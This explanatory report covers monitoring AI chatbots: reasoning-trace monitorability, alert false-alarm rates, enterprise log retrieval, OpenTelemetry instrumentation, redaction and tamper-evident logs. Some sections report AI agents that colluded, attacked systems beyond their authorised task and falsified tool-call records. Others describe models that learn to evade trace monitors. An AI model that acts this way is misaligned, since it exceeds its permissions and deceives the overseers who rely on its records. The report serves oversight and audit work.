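Comparisons between companies are less reliable. For a given length of reasoning, OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-5 scored highest and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored lowest. But OpenAI designed the tests and used GPT-5 as the monitor. It also had to leave out Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 models because those companies return only summaries of the reasoning. In April 2026 the researchers released most of their datasets and their scoring code, described in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026). Outsiders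 can use these to test open-weight models, but they would still lack the raw traces for most hosted models.

### A thousand false alarms

A monitor that performs well in tests can still produce mostly false alerts when the behaviour it looks for is rare. Suppose a chatbot handles 100,000 turns in a month and does something seriously wrong in 10 of them. A monitor that detects 95 per cent of bad turns and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of good ones will flag 9 or 10 of the bad turns and about 1,000 of the good ones. Fewer than 1 per cent of the alerts an administrator opens will therefore reveal a real problem.

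| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Workload | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 10 bad turns in 100,000 | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 99.3% | 3.8% | 10 bad turns in 100,000 | 9.9 | 3,800 | 0.3% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 10 bad turns in 100,000 | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |
| 95% | 1% | 1,000 wrong refusals in 5,000 | 950 | 40 | 96% |

The second row uses the rates METR measured for its detector, which misses almost nothing but would produce nearly four times as many false alerts as the detector in the first row. Guan and colleagues score monitors by multiplying the detection rate by the share of good cases correctly cleared. On this measure, METR's detector scores about 0.96 and the other detector 0.94. Guan and colleagues chose the measure because it is useful for comparing models that misbehave at different rates, but it doesn't show how many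 alerts an administrator should expect.

Reading 1,000 alerts at a minute each would take about 17 hours. The administrator would also see roughly a hundred false alerts for every true one, and might start dismissing them unread. The operator could add a second monitor to check the first one's alerts. If the second had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, about 9 true alerts and 10 false ones would remain. Two models reading the same trace are likely to make some of the same mistakes, so it would help if the second monitor used different evidence, such as the delivery date and the current refund policy.

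An alert is a reason to look at a conversation but is too weak to justify much else. If the monitor were used to detect misuse by employees, an employer who disciplined people on alerts alone would be wrong in about 99 cases out of 100. The operator could more safely use alerts to hold a large payment until somebody has checked it, since a false alarm then delays the payment by only a few minutes.

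False-alarm rates may be lower in real use than in tests. Guan and colleagues expect this for their own monitors, and they report that false alarms have not been a major obstacle in monitoring OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. An operator can measure the rate by running the monitor on a few thousand ordinary conversations before relying on it.

The last row of the table describes a common fault. If the chatbot had wrongly refused 1,000 of the shop's 5,000 refunds in a month, nearly every alert would be correct. Traces are also much easier to use once the operator knows something has gone wrong and roughly where to look.

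### What outsiders learned from the Hugging Face records

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows in unusual detail what outsiders can learn from raw traces. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had been exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

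Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They had access to more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged, and to about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and raw reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

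OpenAI controlled much of this access. The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved. OpenAI had selected the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of this sample, OpenAI provided nearly 1,200 transcripts, selected by a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. METR then substantially revised its report. To check how complete the new set was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had sent each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

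OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. It let METR publish 30 extracts of raw reasoning, but METR had to paraphrase others. METR says that, except where noted in the report, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

The reasoning added most about the agents' motives. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to know how their test was scored, whereas an investigator who saw only their actions might have assumed they were looking for the answers. METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scoring system and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. Scoring was the main motive for about 60 per cent, and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

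The traces also showed that many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another called the activity malicious and did not take part. In a log of actions alone, that agent would look much the same as one that had never come across the attack.

Some of the agents' behaviour made sense only given a mistaken belief that appeared in their reasoning and messages. They expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and check how they had reached their answers, but OpenAI had not set up such a check. This belief explains why many of them were interested in altering the record. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, contained falsified records of tool calls. The ones METR found were small, obvious tests, though it could not rule out subtler cases. The agents showed little interest in altering their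 reasoning. An investigator with only the recorded actions would have been less likely to notice that some were false.

The investigation's main weakness was that nobody could read all the evidence. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents overlooked a large amount of data for one chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was deceptive. METR saw no sign that the agents doing the analysis were lying, but was not confident it would have noticed.

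METR could not explain why many of the agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July. The agreed scope did not cover other questions, including how training had produced the behaviour and whether it was part of a wider pattern. METR said a full investigation that also traced the causes back to training could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026).

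### Training that could empty the trace

These readers' findings all depended on agents writing down what they were doing, and future models may do so less. In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, now the company's chief scientist, co-wrote a paper that called reasoning traces a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI (Gizmodo, *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, 2026).

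Reinforcement learning can make a trace less revealing if the reward depends on what the trace says. A model penalized for writing that it intends to cheat may learn to cheat without writing about it. Guan and colleagues deliberately trained models under simple versions of this pressure and detected that their traces had become harder to monitor. They also found that ordinary reinforcement learning, which doesn't grade the trace, had not made traces materially harder to monitor in the models they examined in 2025.

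OpenAI's policy is to avoid grading traces during training, but in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026) it disclosed that it had done so by mistake for some models. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026), a reviewer at Redwood Research wrote that the evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern that the news would otherwise have caused. The mistake shows that when a provider hides its traces, customers must trust it to be careful as well as honest.

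A clearer warning came with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* (2026) quotes Astra's system card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from earlier models. Even when the monitor could read everything, Astra scored significantly lower on monitorability than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra has more control over what it writes in its trace and is less likely to include incriminating information. Astra sometimes evaded its monitors when OpenAI pushed it to, but OpenAI found no evidence of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text.

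OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is better behaved overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is reassuring only if the flags didn't depend much on reading the trace, because a model that is harder to monitor would also receive fewer flags. Even if a model misbehaves less often, its monitor can miss more cases. In the earlier example, if a new model produced 5 bad turns instead of 10, but the monitor's detection rate fell from 95 to 70 per cent, the expected number of missed cases would rise from 0.5 to 1.5.

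*Astra is hard to monitor* (2026), a commentary on the system card, predicts that within a year trace monitoring will very probably be unable to do what OpenAI now uses it for. OpenAI still relies on trace monitoring, and has extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all outside use of Astra that involves tools. OpenAI also says the results underline the need for methods that don't depend on the trace.

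Models may also need written reasoning less. Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* (2025) estimated that a leading model, when it had to answer immediately, could solve half of the mathematics problems that take a person about 3.5 minutes. That time had been doubling roughly every nine months. With written reasoning, the best models could probably handle problems that take people several hours, so writing still helped with longer problems. But a person needs less than a minute to compare a delivery date with a refund policy. If the estimate carries over from mathematics to customer service, many of a chatbot's routine decisions are already short enough to leave nothing in the trace.

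Design changes could increase the amount of reasoning that models leave unwritten. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes concern about Astra's reported use of looped Transformers, which run a calculation through the same layers several times before producing each token. Each extra pass lets the model do more work without adding any text. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra than about other companies adopting the technique and extending it until nobody could read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

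## What administrators can retrieve

A company that buys a ready-made assistant for its staff gets only the records that the provider's export tools return. Suppose the shop that sold the cracked kettle also buys one, and a stock manager asks it whether the supplier has to take back faulty kettles. The assistant opens the supply contract, misses a clause and answers no, so the shop writes off 400 kettles. Months later, an administrator tries to find out what went wrong.

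An activity record would contain who did what and when, for example that the stock manager started a chat at 10.14 on a Tuesday from an office computer. A content record would contain what the manager and the assistant wrote. Providers often keep the two for different lengths of time and let different people read them, so an administrator may be able to prove that a conversation took place but be unable to read it.

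### Claude Enterprise

Administrators of Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's plan for large organisations, retrieve records through the Compliance API. According to Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API*, only the organisation's primary owner can switch it on. The primary owner then creates access keys, which are long passwords for software. Anthropic's *Set up the Compliance API* explains that each key's permissions, such as reading the activity feed, reading users' content or deleting it, can't be changed later. Anthropic recommends separate keys for reading and deleting, so that a stolen reading key can't be used to delete anything.

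The activity feed records logins, new chats, file uploads and changes to settings. Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* says that entries usually appear within a minute, that Anthropic keeps them for six years, and that they never include the text of a prompt or an answer. The example entry for a new chat in Anthropic's *Compliance API* includes the employee's email address, IP address and browser, and an identifier for the chat.

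With few exceptions, the feed begins when someone first turns on the Compliance API, and Anthropic can't fill in earlier activity. If the shop turned on the API only after discovering the 400 kettles, it would have no entry for the conversation that caused the loss.

The text of ordinary chats comes through a different part of the service. Anthropic keeps it indefinitely unless the organisation sets a limit, which must be at least 30 days. According to Anthropic's *Retrieve and delete chats, files, and projects*, a reviewer can get the messages, the files people attached, and the documents Claude wrote. If a chat continues as a session on Anthropic's servers, the reviewer also gets Claude's tool calls and their results.

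Employees can remove this text themselves by deleting the chat. The Compliance API still lists a deleted chat and the time of its deletion, but the title and messages are blank. A stock manager who noticed the mistake could therefore delete the conversation, and the shop would have only an activity entry, kept for six years, without the messages. Anthropic advises organisations that must keep deleted content to export copies as they go.

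Different rules apply to Cowork, in which Claude carries out longer tasks, and Claude Code, a programming tool. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced that customers could retrieve transcripts of these sessions as well as the chats already available. According to *Design your compliance integration*, Anthropic keeps transcripts of sessions run on an employee's own computer for six years, unless the organisation has set its own period. The period is 30 days for organisations using Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American law on health information. Sessions run in the cloud have no default retention period, and transcripts of Claude's work in Slack disappear if somebody deletes the channel.

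If an organisation shortens its retention period, older transcripts of sessions on employees' computers immediately become unavailable. Lengthening the period again doesn't restore them.

Session transcripts can also leave out part of what Claude read. By default, the service cuts each tool input and each piece of text in a tool result to 10,000 bytes, or about 1,900 English words by OpenAI's rule of thumb. A supply contract can be much longer. If Claude overlooked a clause that came after the cut, the administrator might wrongly conclude that Claude never received it. The administrator can request about a hundred times as much text, but has to know that the option exists. The transcripts also omit images and the definitions of Claude's tools, and those from employees' computers omit the system prompt.

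None of this would help with the original refund, because the shop built its support chatbot on a provider's model, and Anthropic's Compliance API doesn't return prompts or answers from software that calls Claude with an ordinary API key. The activity feed would show administrative events for that account, but the only content record under the shop's control would be its own interaction log.

### The missing reasoning

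According to Anthropic's documentation, session transcripts leave out thinking blocks, the parts of a response that hold the model's reasoning. This applies to sessions on an employee's computer and in the cloud.

Administrators probably can't retrieve reasoning from ordinary chats either, though Anthropic states the exclusion only for session transcripts. Its guide to retrieving chats describes text, tool activity, files and documents. None of the guide's examples contains a thinking block, but Anthropic doesn't say there that it removes them. An organisation could check in a few minutes by asking Claude a hard question and retrieving the conversation.

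The employee may therefore see more than the administrator. Claude's app has shown users summaries of Claude's reasoning since 2025, so the stock manager might have read that Claude "found no clause on returns". An administrator who retrieved the conversation later would see the question, the wrong answer and perhaps the contract, but might not see that summary.

Fear of copying is a poor explanation for leaving reasoning out of an employer's records. A company that wanted to train a model on Claude's summaries could already collect them from its employees' screens or request them through the developer interface. A better reason may be that the reasoning can include guesses about the employee, but that would support restricting who can read it more than leaving it out for everyone.

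If the retrieved record showed that Claude had opened last year's contract, its reasoning would add little. The reasoning would help mainly if Claude had the right text and still gave the wrong answer.

### ChatGPT Enterprise

OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* describes a similar service for ChatGPT Enterprise and for ChatGPT Edu, the version for schools and universities. Only an owner of the organisation's workspace can grant permission to read conversation messages. An owner or an administrator can grant access to some individual log categories, such as sign-ins. The shop could therefore let its security staff investigate a suspicious login without letting them read what colleagues had asked ChatGPT.

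In a December 2025 update to *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024), OpenAI introduced log files that each cover a period of time and can't be altered afterwards. OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days, according to Elastic, which makes software for storing and searching logs. Customers who want to keep them longer must download them, and OpenAI (2025) published sample scripts for doing so.

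In the supplier case, the administrator starts looking several months later, so the logs from that day would be gone if nobody had set up the downloads. An older part of OpenAI's service returns the workspace in its current state, which might still include the conversation if neither the shop's settings nor the stock manager had deleted it.

According to Elastic's description of the logs, a sign-in entry can include the city the person connected from and technical details that help identify the software they used. Other entries cover requests to connected apps and their responses, changes to administrators' settings, and the memory of agents that employees have built. For OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, the log can also include whether somebody approved or refused a suggested tool call.

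Conversation entries contain the message text, the tools the assistant used and any web addresses it cited. They also have a field for whether the chat was temporary, meaning that ChatGPT did not save it to the user's history. This suggests that administrators receive at least some temporary chats. Locking a chat with a PIN hides it from somebody who picks up the employee's phone, but the employer can still retrieve it through the export.

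Elastic lists no field for reasoning text or a reasoning summary. Codex entries instead give the number of reasoning tokens. In one of Elastic's examples, the model received 4,200 tokens and generated 1,800. The entry records 600 reasoning tokens and "medium" effort, but the only text is a one-sentence answer about the code.

This is strong evidence about Codex and slightly weaker evidence about conversations. Elastic wrote the list for its own product and gives "text" merely as an example of a message's content type. OpenAI could in principle send another type that Elastic doesn't describe.

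### Microsoft 365 Copilot and Gemini

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. According to Microsoft's 2025 documentation, Microsoft copies Copilot's prompts and answers into a hidden folder in the employee's mailbox. The employee can't open the folder, and administrators can't simply browse it, but staff with the right role can search it using Purview, Microsoft's set of compliance tools. If the company has a policy of keeping these messages, it still has the copy after the employee deletes the conversation, whereas a Claude user could have removed the text.

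Microsoft keeps a separate audit log of who used Copilot, when, in which program, and which files it drew on, but the log doesn't include the text of the exchange. In 2025 Microsoft kept these entries for 180 days by default, and customers with more expensive licences could keep them for longer. An administrator would need both records to find out which contract Copilot opened and what it then told the stock manager.

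In 2025, Google also separated conversations from activity records for Gemini in Google Workspace, its package of office software. Administrators could use Google Vault, a tool for keeping and searching company data, to find and export conversations from the Gemini app. The activity records, which Google generally kept for six months, showed that somebody had used a Gemini feature but did not include the prompt or the answer.

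The table compares what administrators can retrieve from each product. The entries for Microsoft and Google describe 2025 and may have changed.

| Product and date | Prompts and answers | Tool calls | Reasoning | Retention | Who controls access to the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Enterprise (undated; examples use an October 2026 version of the API) | Yes, unless the user has deleted the chat | Yes; long ones cut by default in session transcripts | Excluded from session transcripts; none shown for ordinary chats | Activity: 6 years. Chats: indefinite by default | Primary owner; an organisation's owner for that organisation only |
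| ChatGPT Enterprise (September 2026) | Yes | Tools used, requests to connected apps, Codex tool calls | No text field listed; token count for Codex | Logs: up to 30 days unless exported | Workspace owner |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (2025) | Yes, in a hidden mailbox folder | Files that Copilot drew on | None documented | Activity: 180 days by default. Text: company policy | Staff with the relevant Purview role |
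| Gemini app in Google Workspace (2025) | Yes, through Vault | None documented | None documented | Activity: generally 6 months. Text: company settings | Administrators with Vault privileges |
| Open-weight model run by the operator | If the operator records them | If the operator records them | Raw trace, if the operator records it | Operator decides | Operator |

### A file access with no entry

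In 2025, when Copilot summarised a document for an employee, Microsoft's audit entry for the exchange sometimes contained no reference to the document. Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio described the problem that August in *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*. Microsoft fixed it the same month, but Korman objected that the company had not told customers, who might still be relying on incomplete records from before the fix.

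A company investigating a leaked contract would normally begin with a list of everyone who had opened the file. An employee who had read the contract only through Copilot might have been missing from that list, and the company would have had no obvious reason to doubt the list.

The hidden mailbox copy could have exposed the omission, because it would have contained a summary of a contract that the audit entry did not mention. Comparing the two kinds of record is a fairly good way to check both, but someone has to suspect a gap first, and a company that keeps only activity records cannot make the comparison.

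Entries can also be missing for ordinary reasons. Anthropic warns that whether viewing a chat creates an entry depends on how the app loads its pages, so a period with messages but no views doesn't necessarily mean that data is missing. Software that downloads the feed one hour at a time can miss an entry that arrives after its hour has closed, so Anthropic recommends overlapping the periods by a few minutes or checking older ones again. Its service doesn't provide a total count to compare with the number of entries downloaded.

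The presence of an entry is therefore more reliable evidence than its absence. If the feed shows that the stock manager uploaded the contract, the administrator can be fairly confident that the upload happened. If there is no such entry, the manager may still have pasted in the text, used a product that the feed doesn't cover, or asked about the contract before anyone turned recording on.

### Administrators who can see reasoning

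Some workplace assistants do show administrators their reasoning. Moveworks sells an assistant that answers employees' questions about topics such as computer problems and leave. Its Chat Playback tool lets administrators review a conversation with a panel of reasoning beside it. Someone investigating the supplier answer could use such a panel to look for where the assistant went wrong.

However, a panel like this may not contain the raw trace. A company that builds its assistant on another provider's model can show the steps its own software took, such as choosing a tool or selecting a document, and add any summary the provider returns. Those steps might not explain why the model misread a contract that the software had correctly selected. Customers should ask where the panel's text comes from before relying on it.

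An operator that runs an open-weight model can see the model's whole reasoning trace. If the shop ran its staff assistant on such a model and stored the reasoning, an administrator could search for "no clause on returns" and find other conversations with the same mistake. The trace might still misrepresent how the model reached its answer, but the shop could test for that.

The shop would then have to do work it otherwise pays a provider to do. It would have to decide how long to keep the traces, who may read them, and how to stop employees from deleting or changing them. It would also have to record who had read them.

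### Who read the records

A few people can use content records to read many private conversations, so a company may need to find out later who did so. Every request to Anthropic's Compliance API creates an entry in the activity feed that includes the access key's identifier. If someone steals a key, the organisation can delete it, which takes effect on the next request, and then search the feed for what the thief retrieved.

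The entry identifies a key but not the person using it. If four people on the shop's legal team use the same program with the same key, the feed shows that the program read the stock manager's chats but not which of the four asked it to. To tell them apart, the shop would need a log inside that program or a separate key for each person.

A provider's own staff may also read customers' conversations. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a feature that adds an entry to the customer's activity feed when an Anthropic employee views covered content. Customers must request the feature, and Anthropic decides whether they are eligible. The entry includes the time, the employee's department, a reason and the message's identifier, but not the employee's name. The reason for viewing is either a safety review or the investigation of an incident affecting the customer. Two other reasons apply when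 Anthropic keeps content for longer than usual, for example as evidence in a report of child abuse.

Suppose a member of Anthropic's Safeguards team opened the conversation about the cracked kettle on a Friday. The shop might not see the entry until Tuesday, because Anthropic allows itself two business days to make it available. To identify the customer, the shop would have to match the message identifier with one in its own log. If it had never stored those identifiers, it would know that somebody had read a message but not which one.

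The feature covers the refund chatbot because the shop built it on the Claude API. It doesn't cover Claude Enterprise, so the shop would get no such entry if Anthropic's staff read the stock manager's chat about the supplier. The Compliance API returns the text of that chat but not of the refund conversation.

Automated scans of conversations for abuse don't create these entries. Anthropic says an empty feed means no person at the company has viewed the content, but this applies only to covered products and only after the two-day delay.

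Customers have to take some of this on trust, though Anthropic is testing a signed log that would reduce how much. Entries can only be added, and customers can check on their own computers that nobody has altered or removed earlier ones. The check couldn't reveal a view that Anthropic's software had failed to record, and missing entries were the problem with Copilot's audit record.

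## How logs are captured, stored and analysed

An operator that builds its own chatbot, as the shop did for refunds, has to set up its own records. Developers add code that produces them, which is called instrumentation. Software then filters the records and sends them to a store. The operator restricts who can read them, analyses them and eventually deletes them. Early choices limit later ones, because the shop can't analyse text it never captured and will struggle to delete a conversation it has copied into four systems.

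### Instrumenting the chatbot

If one developer names a field "model" and another names it "llm_name", a search for either misses half the records. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI prevent this by giving each field an agreed name. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to models and tools. The main fields for the kettle exchange would be:

| Field | Contents | When software records it |
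|---|---|---|
| gen_ai.request.model | The model the shop requested | If available |
| gen_ai.response.model | The exact model that replied | By recommendation |
| gen_ai.usage.input_tokens and output_tokens | Token counts | By recommendation |
| gen_ai.conversation.id | An identifier shared by all turns | If available |
| gen_ai.tool.name | "look_up_order" | By recommendation |
| gen_ai.tool.call.arguments and result | The order number and delivery date | Only if the shop opts in |
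| gen_ai.input.messages and output.messages | The text of the exchange | Only if the shop opts in |

The first two fields can differ. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) gives an example in which a request names "gpt-4o" and a dated version of that model answers. If the chatbot began wrongly refusing requests on the day the provider changed versions, only the second field would show the version change.

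Instrumentation fills in the conversation identifier only when one is readily available. A shop whose own software keeps the conversation history may have to add the identifier itself. Otherwise, five turns with one customer will look like five unrelated requests in the logs.

OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* recommends logging at least an identifier and a relevance score for each retrieved document, but this minimum doesn't include the version. If a shop's chatbot retrieved last year's refund policy, the log might contain the same identifier as it would for the current policy. The shop can avoid this by giving each version its own identifier.

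The record can include reasoning as a token count and as text. The output total already includes the reasoning count, so adding them together would count the reasoning twice. OpenTelemetry's *GenAI Util*, a Python library, has a message part labelled "reasoning" for the text. It holds whatever reasoning the provider returned, with no field for whether this was the raw trace or a summary. An administrator who finds "Checked the refund policy" under that label could mistake a summary for the model's own words, so the shop should record which form it requested.

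The conventions are still changing. According to Greptime, OpenTelemetry formed the group responsible for them in April 2024, and every release from version 1.37 to version 1.41 changed them. They moved to a separate repository in June 2026. Boyu Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that this repository had no official release as of 21 August 2026 and still listed the conventions as "Development", which means names can change. Version 1.37, for example, renamed the field for the provider. Existing software keeps emitting the old names unless a developer chooses the new ones, so an organisation running both old and new programs may have to search its logs for both names.

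### Why text capture is off by default

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, an early version of the conventions, gave three reasons for letting developers turn text capture off. Users may type sensitive information that they don't want sent to a monitoring system. Prompts can be too large for such systems to handle, and sending a lot of text can slow the chatbot down. The current version leaves capture off by default and gives storage costs, regulation, and the need for different access rules for operational data and users' data as further reasons.

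Access is probably the most important point for the shop. An engineer investigating slow replies needs timings and error codes, not customers' messages. But if the shop installs the instrumentation and keeps the default settings, it will have no record of what was said about the kettle.

OpenTelemetry describes two ways to capture text. The shop can attach it to the span, which suits testing, or put it in a separate store and leave only a reference on the span, which OpenTelemetry recommends for sensitive data or large volumes. With a separate store, the kettle exchange would go like this:

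1. The model finishes its reply, and the instrumentation passes the messages to a hook, a function that the shop's developers supply.
2. The hook removes identifying details and writes the text to the store.
3. It puts the address of the stored text on the span.
4. An engineer who opens the request trace sees the timings and the address. Only someone with permission to use the store can open the text.

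The shop can then keep timings for a year and let 30 engineers read them, but keep text for a month and let only three administrators read it.

This design can mislead anyone who checks only the main settings. OpenTelemetry says the hook should run regardless of the settings that control text on spans and of whether the system keeps the request trace. A shop could therefore turn off text capture on spans and keep only 1 per cent of its request traces, yet still store the text of every conversation.

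The shop could also be losing text without noticing. The Python library queues up to 20 uploads by default and drops new ones when the queue is full. It also logs any error in the hook and lets the chatbot carry on, so a customer never sees a fault caused by logging. At 100,000 turns a day through one process, with one upload per turn, the queue would fill about 17 seconds after the log store stopped responding. The shop should count dropped uploads, since a fault that disables the log store may be the one the shop later needs to investigate.

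### Removing identifying details

Redaction replaces identifying details with labels, so "I'm Ana Ruiz, 14 Mill Lane" becomes "I'm [name], [address]". Software can find card numbers and email addresses by their pattern. Names and street addresses are less regular, so developers generally use a model trained to recognise them, or instruct a language model to leave them out.

It is best to redact text before it leaves the chatbot's own process. OpenTelemetry's hook can do this, because any text that also goes onto the span should be the version the hook has edited. The shop has to redact tool results and reasoning as well as the customer's message, since "Ana Ruiz's kettle arrived 21 days ago" identifies her just as clearly in a reasoning trace.

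Even a small error rate leaves many identifying details in the logs. Suppose, for illustration, that one turn in ten contains such a detail and that the software finds 98 per cent of them. With 100,000 turns a day, it would miss 200 details a day, or 36,000 over 180 days. A supplier's accuracy figure may not hold for another chatbot's logs, because accuracy depends on the language, the kind of detail and how carefully people type.

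The shop can measure its own miss rate by having a reviewer mark every identifying detail in a few hundred conversations and then running the software on them. If the software missed 10 of 500 details, the estimated rate would be 2 per cent, with a plausible range of about 1 to 3.6 per cent. The reviewer should also count harmless text that the software removed, since a log is less useful if the software has replaced the model of kettle with "[name]".

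If a shop redacts account numbers from its chatbot logs, it is hard to see that two complaints came from the same customer. The shop can instead replace each number with a pseudonym, a code that stays the same across conversations. An ordinary hash, a function that turns any text into a fixed-length string, is a poor way to produce the code because anyone with a list of account numbers could hash them all and look for matches. A keyed hash also requires a secret, which the shop can keep from the people who read the logs. Customers may still be identifiable from what they say, for instance if they mention a rare illness and a small village.

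### How much text there is

Log volume depends mostly on material the customer never sees, such as retrieved documents and reasoning. For example, a chatbot might handle 20,000 conversations a day with five turns each, and each turn might contain 100 tokens of user text, 2,000 of retrieved documents, 1,000 of reasoning and 150 of answer. At 4 bytes a token, those 3,250 tokens take up 13,000 bytes, so 100,000 turns produce 1.3 gigabytes a day, or 234 gigabytes over 180 days. The user's text and the answers make up less than 8 per cent of that total.

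The total volume stored rises if each turn's record repeats the earlier turns. This can easily happen because the standard field for input messages holds the whole chat history the model received. In a conversation of *n* turns, repeating the history each time multiplies the volume by (*n* + 1)/2, which is 3 for five turns and 10.5 for twenty.

| What the shop stores for each turn | Per day | Over 180 days |
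|---|---|---|
| All text from that turn, with documents as references | 0.5 GB | 90 GB |
| All text from that turn | 1.3 GB | 234 GB |
| The same, plus earlier questions and answers | 1.5 GB | 270 GB |
| The same, plus everything from earlier turns | 3.9 GB | 702 GB |

The option in the first row is the cheapest, but it works only if the shop also keeps every version of every document. The figures would differ for a shop with a hosted model, which would usually have a summary or an encrypted block instead of the 1,000 tokens of readable reasoning.

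These totals are all small. At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing 234 gigabytes would cost less than $5 a month, although a monitoring service that makes all the text searchable may charge much more. Storage cost is therefore a weak reason for a business of this size to delete conversations, and privacy is a better one.

### Which conversations to keep

Many monitoring systems keep a random sample of requests, which is good for finding common problems but often misses rare ones. If a serious failure occurs in 1 of every 5,000 turns, 100,000 turns will contain about 20 failures. A random 1 per cent sample would have 1,000 turns, and an administrator who read all of them would have about an 18 per cent chance of finding at least one failure (1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^1,000).

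The alternative is to keep every turn that a monitor flagged, that ended in an error or that a customer complained about. In the table, these turns are assumed to make up 2 per cent of all turns and include 12 of the 20 failures.

| Rule | Turns kept per day | Failures expected among them | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 1% | 1,000 | 0.2 | 18% |
| Random 14% | 14,000 | 2.8 | 95% |
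| All flagged, failed or complained of | 2,000 | 12 | Nearly 100% |
| The same, plus 1% of the rest | 2,980 | 12.1 | Nearly 100% |

The random sample in the last row finds almost no extra failures, but the shop still needs it because no signal will ever reveal the other eight failures a day, such as a polite refusal that the customer accepts. The sample also shows how common a problem is. Failures make up 0.6 per cent of the flagged turns, 30 times the true rate, so a manager who looked only at flagged turns would think the chatbot much worse than it is.

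The timing of the decision also affects which records can be kept. OpenTelemetry lists the operation type, provider, requested model, and server address and port as fields that should be available when a span begins, so that software can decide then whether to keep it. With these fields, the shop could keep every call to a newly installed model, but it couldn't predict which replies would be wrong. A system that decides when the request ends can keep all the errors, but it can't predict which turns customers will complain about later.

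To deal with this, the shop could keep all text for 30 days, and after that only the 2,980 turns a day in the last row. It would then hold about 45 gigabytes after 180 days instead of 234. It could keep metrics for years, because they contain no text. For the turns it selects, it would do better to keep the whole conversation, since the cause of a bad reply is often a few turns earlier. Some evidence would still be lost. If a mistake takes months to discover, like the assistant's answer about the supplier contract, the text will still be there only if something flagged it or the random sample included it.

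### Keys, and proof that nobody changed the record

Encryption protects stored logs even if someone bypasses the access rules, for instance by copying the disk, provided the keys are kept elsewhere. A common design encrypts each conversation with its own key, then encrypts those keys with a master key held in a separate system. An engineer who can manage the storage but can't use the master key sees only unreadable files.

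Separate keys also make deletion easier. If the shop destroys one conversation's key, every encrypted copy of that conversation becomes unreadable, including those in backups that would be slow to edit.

An auditor or a court worries instead that the shop itself might have changed the record. A hash chain makes such a change detectable. For each new record, software computes a hash of the record together with the previous hash. If someone later changes "limit is 14" to "limit is 30", that record's hash changes, and so does every hash after it. The shop could hide the change by recomputing the chain, so it should regularly give the latest hash to someone outside the company, who can later check it against the chain.

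The shop can delete texts without breaking the chain if it chains only their hashes and keeps the texts themselves elsewhere. Removing a record from the chain itself would break it. The shop should add a random string to each text before hashing it, and delete the string along with the text. Otherwise someone could guess a short message, such as "My kettle is cracked", and check the guess against the remaining hash.

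A hash chain proves only that a record hasn't changed since it entered the chain. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified records of their own tool calls, and a hash chain would have preserved those false records.

### Counting and grading

Metrics take the fewest resources to analyse, and software can compute them for every request without anyone reading text. According to Greptime, the two metrics operators use most are each operation's duration and token count. Software sorts the token counts into ranges whose limits increase fourfold, such as 64 to 256 and 256 to 1,024. These ranges can hide a change, since a typical reply could grow from 300 tokens to 1,000 and stay in the same range, although the average would more than triple.

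Metrics are more useful when the shop breaks them down by version. If the refusal rate jumps from 8 to 14 per cent on the day somebody edits the refund policy, the shop can start by checking that edit.

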